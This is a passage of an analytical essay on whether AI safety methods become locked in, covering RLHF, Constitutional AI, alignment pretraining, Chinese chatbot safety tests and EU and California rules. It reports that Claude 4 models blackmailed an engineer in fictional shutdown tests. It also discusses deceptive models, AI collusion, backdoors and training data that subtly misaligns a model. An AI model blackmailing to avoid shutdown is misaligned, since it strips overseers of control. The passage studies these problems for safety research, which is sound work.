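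2. Developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score *r*. The scores have to predict people's choices. The usual formula puts the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B at *e*^(*r*A) / (*e*^(*r*A) + *e*^(*r*B)), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance and a lead of two points means 88%. Chess ratings work in much the same way.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model so that its scores rise.

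The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, so a language model trained solely to maximise its score may learn to produce answers that score well but people would dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training maximises the average, over the model's answers *y*, of *r*(*y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)), where *r*(*y*) is the reward model's score, *π*₀ and *π* are the probabilities that the original and adjusted models give that answer, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

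The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(*r*/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the original model gives a vague answer 90% of the time and a clear one 10% of the time, and the clear answer scores one point higher. The clear answer's share rises to 45% with *β* at 0.5 and to 94% with *β* at 0.2. An answer the original model would never give keeps a probability of zero. The method mostly changes how often a model gives answers it could already produce, so it needs a capable base model.

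### From simulated robots to chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern neural networks. The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down, and they linked this problem to worries about AI systems pursuing the wrong objective. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from video games and simulated robots and chose the better clip in each pair, usually in three to five seconds. The researchers used about an hour of these choices to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

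OpenAI later used the method to improve text summaries, and then to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions in general. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers to provide training data for a reward model.

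The main, commercially striking result was that raters preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred the one trained on feedback 85% of the time. On tasks restricted to information in a supplied text, the feedback-trained model made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

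The training did not significantly reduce social bias, and it worsened results on some standard language tests until the team mixed in more of the original training. The people who supplied the training data also did most of the judging, though raters who had supplied none preferred the new models at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues note that the method fits a model to the preferences of particular people, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

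A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers had a financial reason to adopt training on human feedback even if they cared nothing about safety. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way, and other developers followed. Unlike light-water reactors, human feedback needed no government support to find its first users, because its safety benefits came with a product that customers liked better.

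A competing method appeared within the same year. In December 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which described training a model on a short list of written principles. Anthropic used a model instead of people to compare answers for harmfulness, but kept the rest of the procedure, including the reward model and the final optimisation. The new method replaced much of the human labour, which was the slowest and most expensive part of the old one, without requiring developers to start again.

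### What builds up with use

Human feedback becomes easier to use as people use it. When OpenAI trained its first instruction-following models, contractors had to invent many of the requests themselves because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. Once an early version was available, customers sent instructions all the time, and these made up most of the requests in the later training data. Customers improved the next version by using the current one, which is almost exactly what Arthur meant by learning by using.

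In Arthur's model, though, each adoption helps every later adopter, whereas these records helped only OpenAI. They also do little to favour human feedback over rival methods, because a large collection of real requests is just as useful to a developer who wants another model to judge the answers.

Suppliers have also developed around the method. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for its model Claude Opus 4.5 lists data from labelling services and paid contractors among the training material. Workers hired through online platforms choose between answers, but they also evaluate the model's safety and try to make it misbehave. A supplier of these workers could survive a change of method by giving them different tasks.

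Free software and data provide the clearest returns that pass from one organisation to another. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied an unusual safety method in *Alignment Pretraining* and copied an open-source recipe for the later stages of training to keep the work simple. The recipe used 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers in a newer variant of preference training that adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model. Its safety examples mostly dealt with misuse and offensive content, whereas Tice and colleagues were studying deception and power-seeking. They think this mismatch may explain why their best model behaved slightly worse after the later training. Reusing the recipe saved them effort, but it also meant that their training reflected the priorities of the people who had made it.

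Skills are another possible source of returns. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that years spent mastering one framework give researchers a strong reason to stay with it, and that grant reviewers find familiar work easier to judge feasible. This argument is about science in general and includes no evidence on AI developers. A long run of uneventful releases may matter more. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, warn that where no mature safety standard exists, common practice becomes the baseline, and people take the absence of disaster as evidence that it is safe. Early orders for light-water reactors had a similar effect on later buyers.

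### What it costs a developer to switch

Unlike the buyers in Arthur's model, AI developers choose a training method again every few months. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, with versions 4.6 and 4.8 in between. A method can lock in a developer only through things that carry over from one model to the next, such as data, software and habits.

The best-documented change of method followed a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in May 2025. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that in fictional test scenarios where the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. Nearly all of their safety training data was ordinary human feedback on chat conversations without tool use. That had been enough for chatbots, but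 the good behaviour did not reliably carry over to agents.

Anthropic trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations much like those in the tests, but this reduced the model's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The company also tried picking the examples with its existing reward model, an expensive product of earlier human feedback. That worked even worse, apparently because the reward model was bad at identifying proper conduct in such situations.

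Training on examples in which the assistant explained its ethical reasons cut the rate to about 3%. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of conversations in which Claude advised a person facing a moral dilemma worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation scenarios. Anthropic also trained models on documents about its written principles and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

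Some older training material remained useful. Anthropic added descriptions of tools to its existing chat exercises without changing the users' requests. Models trained on the mixture improved faster on the agent tests, by a small but significant margin, even though the exercises never required the tools.

Anthropic says it has applied the new techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which came out about six months after Claude 4. The company designed most of the tests and reported the results itself, so the size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. The speed of the change is less doubtful, and it suggests that developers can switch between methods of this kind easily. Anthropic also found the fault by testing the models during training. If no test had revealed it, the company would have had no reason to switch.

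Paid workers still choose between answers, but this human feedback is now only one part of training. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists both human feedback and AI feedback as training techniques. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a much longer statement of principles that Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines the purpose of the later training as matching the values in that document.

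Other recent work also goes beyond asking people which answer they like. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the rules they were meant to follow, then on alignment examples. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values if their documents discussed different rules. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found that they also improved on subjects not used in training.

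None of these developers had to ask a regulator before changing methods. An official test that rewarded refusals, as China's safety tests for generative AI do, would have made switching harder, because a developer would have had to show that the new method still produced enough refusals.

### Hardware and the wider practice

All of these methods start from a large language model and correct its behaviour, mostly after the main training. This wider practice is a stronger candidate for lock-in than human feedback, because a developer can replace human feedback with AI feedback in one model generation and still depend entirely on the wider practice.

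One argument for that view comes from *The Hardware Lottery*, a 2020 essay by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Researchers had worked out many of the basic ideas behind neural networks decades before the networks became practical. Graphics chips, developed largely for video games, turned out to be good at the many simultaneous multiplications that neural networks need. Once the networks succeeded, manufacturers designed chips specially for them, which made it more expensive to try ideas that need different hardware.

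The argument explains little about the success of human feedback, because the closest alternatives to human feedback run on the same chips. It better explains why developers build large neural networks. A safety method that required a different kind of system would have to compete with systems supported by decades of investment in hardware.

Even methods that suit today's chips can be hard to adopt. Dung and Mai discuss Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would still use neural networks, but the long-term plan involves training its main components from scratch for a different purpose. A developer could not simply adjust an existing language model, and the resulting system would probably be much less capable for the foreseeable future.

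This is a large switching cost, but it does not prove harmful lock-in. Language models may dominate because they are the most capable systems anyone knows how to build. Nobody has built a Scientist AI of comparable power, so nobody knows whether it would be safer in practice.

### Failure modes that cheap methods share

Even if developers can easily combine several safety methods, which one is most entrenched may still matter, depending on whether the methods fail under different conditions. Dung and Mai give an example with ten methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If all ten fail under the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing.

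Even a partial overlap in weaknesses removes much of the benefit of using several methods. Suppose three methods each fail 10% of the time, and half of each method's failures come from a condition that defeats all three. The chance that all three fail is then just over 5%, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth method with the same weakness would barely reduce that chance.

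To look for such overlaps, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers are unwilling to bear the method's cost or the loss of performance;
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour;
- AI systems collude with each other;
- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly;
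- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The counts below come from their summary table.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People compare answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | A model compares answers using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
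| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not act | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among AI helpers, and a new model learns from the combined work | 2 | 0 |

Human feedback avoids two of the seven conditions because it is cheap enough for developers to use and because people do the judging, which gives AI systems no opportunity to collude. It fails under the other five, as do AI feedback and weak-to-strong training. By this analysis, adding either of those techniques to human feedback gives a developer no protection against the conditions under which human feedback fails. Much of the industry has partly moved from human judgements to written principles, but this leaves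 most of the weaknesses in place.

The techniques with the fewest weaknesses in the table are mostly the hardest to adopt. Scientist AI and iterated amplification both greatly reduce performance or require a lot of human labour. Representation engineering is an exception because it does little of either, though it may fail if the model learned to deceive before researchers applied the technique. Dung and Mai suggest combining it with debate, since poor generalisation is the only weakness that would defeat both. But they know of no highly capable general system that developers have trained through debate.

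These results come from reasoning about the methods and reading earlier studies, not from experiments, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. The counts give likely and remote failures the same weight. The table also contradicts the text in places. For example, it lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. The comparison leaves out filters, monitoring and safety evaluations, which developers also use and which may fail in different ways. Still, the overlap among the three cheap methods does not depend on fine distinctions, because all three require a person or an AI system to recognise good answers, and all three require what the model learns to generalise to new situations.

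### A test of entry: alignment pretraining

Alignment pretraining tries to shape a model before the stage where human feedback is normally used. Language models' training text includes a lot of material about AI, such as science fiction and research papers about AIs that deceive people. Tice and colleagues suspected that models learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they added about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs face high-stakes choices and behave well.

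The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, while the model trained with the added documents did so 9% of the time. The documents described situations like those in the questions, which could have inflated the result. But the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, on a separate set of questions with no matching documents. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped much less.

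The effect persisted after later training. After both models went through the same standard correction, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the other model did so 9% of the time. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

The method was also cheap to try. A full training run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $40,000 to $60,000 at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. Developers can get most of the benefit without a full run by training a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from artificial documents. After the later training, a model made this way chose badly in 15% of cases, compared with 13% for the version trained on such documents throughout.

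Larger developers soon ran their own trials. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used data released by Tice and colleagues to train a model about the size of its o4-mini. One version was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained intensively in mathematics, coding and reasoning. They still ranked in the expected order on the original questions, but the gaps were smaller than before. On tests of agents, their average scores were about the same. In conversation, even the version trained on documents about bad behaviour did at least as well as the one trained on neither set, so the documents may simply have made the subject more prominent.

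Anthropic's results are more favourable. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training and added to those of other methods. However, the two companies ran different tests. Anthropic's documents described its own principles, and its later training included safety exercises, while OpenAI used fictional scenarios and left out safety training to isolate the effect.

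*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) reported a harsher test, in which models of up to 110 billion parameters assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented task. The researchers trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples of the task. In these examples the fair choice was also the cheapest, so they could not show on their own which motive was right. When the two choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

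Ordinary conversation did not reveal the change, because both versions of the model discussed and endorsed the charter about equally. Reading about a rule was also a weak substitute for practising it. Compliance with two rules that the model had read about but never practised rose from 19% to 53%. The task was artificial and the team ran most conditions only once, but real training data can easily contain a small share of conflicting examples. On this evidence, alignment pretraining can support later correction but cannot yet replace it.

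Even so, its history is evidence against lock-in among methods of this kind. A small research group could afford to test a different idea, large companies tried versions of it, and work continued after one disappointing trial, whereas early failures ended several reactor designs. A British government programme part-funded Baines and colleagues' search for the method's weaknesses.

But alignment pretraining was easy to try because it only adds text to a process developers already run. Scientist AI would ask them to give up much of that process, and probably much of the performance that sells their products. Dung and Mai expect private developers to refuse for fear of falling behind. They suggest that publicly financed projects with substantial resources may be better placed to pursue it.

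## China's safety tests for generative AI

A Chinese developer must assess a chatbot against a national standard before opening it to the public. Under the standard's reference tests, the model should refuse at least 95% of one set of questions and no more than 5% of another. If written tests can steer developers towards particular safety methods, the effect should be easy to see with tests this exact.

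### The filing and the standard behind it

The legal basis for the tests is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven Chinese central government bodies issued jointly. The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research that never reaches the public. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, and respect privacy and intellectual property. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. Officials can suspend a service if the provider refuses to make corrections. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang think the Measures focus particularly on the safety of information content.

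Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A company that only builds on a model already filed registers with a local office instead. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

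The Measures contain no pass marks. SAC/TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set them in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003. Providers could assess themselves against the document or hire an outside assessor, and they submitted the report with their filing. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

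### The tests and their pass marks

Both documents use the same list of 31 risks. Eight concern socialist core values, from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to promoting pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and answers that are badly wrong or useless in sensitive fields such as medicine. The table gives the current figures, with "clean" meaning free of the listed risks.

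| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample, no size given | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each kind (text, images, audio, video) | 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the total | 98% clean |
| The model's answers, by hand and by software | 1,000 questions for each check | 90% clean |
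| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Providers prepare the test materials themselves. They must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight political and social risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. They also need three sets of questions, updated monthly, with at least 2,000 for testing the model's answers, at least 500 that it should refuse, and at least 500 that it should not refuse. This last set must cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, so a developer can't pass by making a model refuse everything about China.

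The letters GB/T mean that the standard is recommended. The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for answers are in its main requirements, while the other figures are in an appendix marked "for reference". But one of the standard's stated purposes is to support the filing process, so providers have a reason to meet all the figures.

### A model that passes and a model that fails

Suppose two developers test their chatbots on the smallest permitted samples, and the hand and software checks agree.

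| | Pass mark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers, out of 1,000 | At least 900 | 930 | 985 |
| Refusals, out of 300 questions to refuse | At least 285 | 288 | 299 |
| Refusals, out of 300 questions to answer | No more than 15 | 12 | 24 |
| Result | | Passes | Fails |

Model B gives fewer risky answers but fails because it refuses 8% of the harmless questions. That is a sensible reason to fail a product, since it would turn away ordinary users. Model A passes even though 70 of its answers contained a listed risk and it answered 12 questions it should have refused. The count also doesn't factor in severity, so an insult about somebody's occupation counts as much as a call to terrorism.

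Chance also affects the result, because 300 questions is a small sample. A model that would refuse 97% of all such questions has about a 98% chance of passing that part of the test. One that would refuse only 93% still has about a 10% chance, and the standard doesn't limit how many samples a provider may draw.

The developer can also train on questions like those in the test. The standard suggests building a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, using it to improve the model and then testing again. It does not tell the developer to keep a separate set of questions for the final assessment. A model may therefore score highly only because it has learned its developer's questions, although the CAC also sends teams to check models.

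### What earns credit and what does not

The 90% test applies to what the model produces before any other software processes it. An output filter therefore doesn't help a model pass, much as a fire barrier didn't help furniture pass California's test. To pass, a developer has to clean the training data or train the model to refuse and to answer safely. The standard separately requires providers to screen users' questions with keywords, classifiers or similar tools. For models that run on phones and other devices, it also calls for keyword libraries or similar technology to check what the model generates.

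Most of the other approaches would not improve a developer's results in these counts. Interpretability research might show that a model was hiding its aims, and a proof might establish that the software around it could never send data to a stranger, but neither would change a refusal rate. A requirement introduced in 2025 is a partial exception. Developers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Assessors look for a technical plan and inspection records, but there is no pass rate. A developer could get credit for using interpretability tools in these inspections.

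TC260-003 also told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to the use of AI to create biological or chemical weapons. It included no tests for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. A developer working on deception risks now has no test score or passage in the standard to cite.

The data checks have a similar gap. They look for forbidden content, but a model can learn bad behaviour from data that contains none. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. For example, the few crew lists that shifted a model towards profit in the trading-voyage experiment would match hardly any of the 10,000 keywords.

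### How models behave under the rules

Pan and Xu make the fullest comparison in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each, in 2023 and 2025. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time (DeepSeek about 36%), and the five American models refused less than 3%.

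The models differed in accuracy as well as in refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu took many of their questions from subjects the government had already censored, so these rates don't show how often Chinese chatbots refuse ordinary users' questions. They also warn that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the gap, but two of their results make that likely. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which a general weakness in the models would not explain. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was a version of ChatGLM released before the Measures took effect. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because it is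 only one model from one company.

Enforcement also encourages the methods that the tests reward. During a CAC campaign from April to July 2025, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved their software for blocking political and pornographic content.

Developers have added safeguards beyond training, mostly more filters. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, examined five popular chat services, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and found separate filters for users' questions, the models' answers and search results. They consider training alone too unreliable to satisfy rules that the state strictly enforces, and they call the blocking techniques dated. Baidu, Alibaba and other large firms had spent years filtering earlier internet services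 and already had the tools and staff when the AI rules arrived, so some of the reliance on keyword lists predates the tests.

There is little evidence of other safety work. In 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security had local police inspect models and services that had completed the filing or registration. Most operators still concentrated their resources on reducing wrong statements in model outputs and lacked verifiable control over how their outputs and data were used, according to *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The bureau also complained of firms that bought security equipment and left it idle.

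That is what one would expect if the tests had drawn effort towards what they measure. But the bureau gave no figures, and it was looking for data controls and network security, so its findings are little help in judging whether China's leading laboratories also study deception or interpretability.

### Models that leave China

The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a developer could build a separate, less restricted model for other users. Limited evidence suggests that developers often don't. Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused somewhat less often in English than in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

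Openly released models allow a cleaner comparison of the two kinds of safeguard, because downloading a model leaves out any filter on the provider's server but keeps the behavior learned in training. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) studied Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained for their own use, and found that some still gave politically correct answers by Chinese standards. The Japanese companies were not subject to Chinese rules, so the effects of the original training persisted in those models without the obligation that probably produced them.

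This persistence concerns how the models respond to questions about China. It does not show that foreign developers have adopted Chinese test methods, or that Japanese firms would find the behavior expensive to remove.

### The case for fixed tests

With a fixed test, a company knows in advance what it has to do. The Measures require a security assessment but don't indicate what a satisfactory one looks like. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, credits TC260-003 with establishing a clear standard for the assessment.

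Fixed tests are also quick. The drafters of the 2025 standard described safety baselines as "urgently necessary" because generative AI was spreading and bringing new risks. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives the number of completed filings as 611 in November 2025, and that number roughly doubled in a year. The Orange Book's evaluators were far slower, but they examined each product more closely, whereas a Chinese provider can do much of the assessment itself.

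The third argument is equal treatment. A start-up and Alibaba must meet the same 95% threshold, which leaves an official less room to favour a well-connected firm. But the treatment is not fully equal, because some of the regulated companies helped write the tests. About 40 organisations drafted the 2025 standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. These companies brought knowledge that officials lacked, but they had no reason to propose a test their own models would fail.

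None of these arguments depends on the tests measuring safety well. The police bureau that inspected the filed models said that filing is an entry procedure and not proof of safety.

### Have the tests locked anything in?

The drafters have revised the requirements often. SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) appeared in October 2023, and the finished version, TC260-003, in February 2024. SESEC reported that the committee invited companies in April 2024 to join pilot trials of a national standard. A draft of that standard followed in May, and the final version in April 2025.

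The 5%, 90%, 95%, 96% and 98% thresholds are the same in the 2024 and 2025 documents, as are the sizes of the keyword list and the question banks. Some details became more flexible. Under TC260-003, providers were to act against a user who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets providers choose the threshold.

A more important change, in the opposite direction, was the removal of a clause that had given unfamiliar methods a route to approval, at least on paper. Under that clause in TC260-003, a provider that used a different measure could explain it and submit proof that it achieved the same safety effect. The 2025 standard has no such clause. Providers may still be able to argue for an alternative, since the detailed tests are only for reference, but they can no longer cite a provision that explicitly allows one.

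All this amounts to a strong official preference for certain methods, but not lock-in. Developers who use filtering and refusal training can still use other approaches, and there is no documented case of a promising Chinese safety method losing funding or staff because of the tests. Because the rules are still in force, nobody can see what developers would do without them. Many would presumably keep some filters and refusal training, which are common outside China too, and drop much of the political content.

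China is drafting an international standard with other countries on risks such as deepfakes and poisoned models, according to 新华网's *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026), a state news report that does not mention pass rates. 新浪网's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reports that the committee's AI working group met in July 2026 to discuss a mandatory national standard for AI agents and guides for six fields, including finance and health. Agents do harm through their actions, and Anthropic had already found that good behaviour in chat did not reliably carry over to agents. If the drafters still build the agent standard around keyword lists and refusal rates, that will be better evidence of lock-in than the chatbot rules are.

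## The EU code of practice and California's SB 53

The European Union and California let developers of the most capable AI models mostly choose their own safety methods, rather than setting pass marks like those in China's chatbot tests. Developers must still account for their methods in a set form, by evaluating the model, documenting how they manage its risks, and reporting serious incidents. These rules could entrench a particular way of showing that a model is safe, though they are unlikely to entrench a training method.

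### The EU's duties and the code of practice

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then:

- evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
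- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

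The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. A voluntary code of practice supplies that detail. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from developers and civil society, and the final text came out in July 2025. Only its safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page, developers can rely on this chapter to comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta publicly refused to sign.

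A signatory first writes a safety framework, a document explaining how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept. For each model, it then considers at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of human control, large-scale manipulation of people, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It runs evaluations, compares the results with the limits in its framework, adds safeguards where necessary and sends the AI Office a report. The first full assessment should be complete before the model goes on the market, according to *Transparency, copyright, security*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys.

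The code gives signatories a wide choice of safeguards. Its examples, none of them mandatory, include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, releasing it in stages and giving quantitative guarantees about its behaviour. A proof about a model's behaviour could count as a safeguard, but the developer would still have to run evaluations, because the Act itself requires them.

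A developer can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. It can also sign and use a method the code doesn't list, because the safety chapter says that more efficient methods with equal or better results should count as advances. China's drafters removed a comparable clause from their standard in 2025.

One provision of the EU code may favour familiar designs. It relaxes some duties, including external evaluation, for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the developer must know of no difference in architecture or behaviour between the two that could be expected to raise the risk. This avoids a full assessment of each minor update, but a developer with an unusual system would find the condition harder to meet. American nuclear regulators have similarly good reasons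 for giving unfamiliar reactors closer scrutiny, which also favours familiar designs.

The Act sets no date for revising the code but directs the AI Office to encourage a review when appropriate, particularly as formal standards emerge.

### Harmonised standards and their delay

The code is a stopgap until the EU has harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies that follow these standards will get a presumption of conformity, meaning they are presumed to meet the legal requirements the standards cover. Following the code does not give them this presumption, so a method written into a harmonised standard would have a stronger advantage than one mentioned in the code.

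The standards are late. CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, partly because firms had no standards to follow. The proposal would move the rules' start date from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

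The Commission's request for standards covered high-risk systems but not general-purpose models, so the code may remain the main guide for large developers for years. The delay limits the risk of locking in a poor method, because no method yet carries a presumption of conformity. But it also extends the use of a code that its drafters meant to be temporary.

### Can anyone standardise the frontier?

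For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as a case study. They conclude that the traditional international bodies should not try to standardise the newest safety problems. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) takes 18, 24 or 36 months to write. Anthropic released three newer versions of Claude Opus in the eight months after version 4.5, so even the quickest ISO standard would probably appear several versions after the model its drafters started with.

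Besides being slow, ISO works by consensus, and experts do not yet agree on what fairness means for a system that writes text on any subject. One interviewee pointed out that an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to apply in Britain. By one estimate, newcomers need more than 18 months to learn the procedures. Some large technology companies pay people to work on standards full time and place experts on several national committees, each of which has one vote, while OpenAI and some other leading AI developers were largely absent. Companies that do not build the most advanced models could therefore strongly influence a committee's rules for frontier models.

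Roberts and Ziosi propose that ISO and similar bodies standardise well-understood matters, such as how a company assigns responsibility for risk. Government AI safety institutes and industry groups would write the detailed test methods, which they could replace quickly. They argue that speeding up the traditional bodies would be worse, because fast-track procedures get less scrutiny and are easier for companies to capture.

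This division would reduce the danger of lock-in, since the part most likely to be wrong would be the easiest to change. But someone still has to write the details, and industry groups are closer to the large developers than ISO is. The study also covers only fairness, which researchers have worked on for much longer than deception or loss of control. Its conclusion probably applies even more strongly to those subjects, though the interviews did not test that.

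One alternative is to leave standards voluntary and let developers pick whichever proves useful. The internet developed this way. ISO tried to write the internet's technical standards but lost to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a newer and more flexible body. A voluntary standard is also easy to abandon, because nobody has to change a law first. It can also lead to a better rule, as when California replaced its furniture fire test with one based on a voluntary standard that most manufacturers already met.

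Roberts and Ziosi doubt that AI safety standards will spread the way internet standards did. Firms have a reason to adopt internet standards because a computer that ignores them cannot connect, but a safety standard mainly protects other people, and a developer may gain by ignoring it. Their interviewees said that few organisations had adopted the existing international AI standards, and that legal recognition and certification were the two most likely ways to change this. Legal recognition would give the standards more influence, which would also make a bad standard more harmful.

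### SB 53 and the laws like it

California took a lighter approach than the EU. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, turned much of that advice into law. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch".

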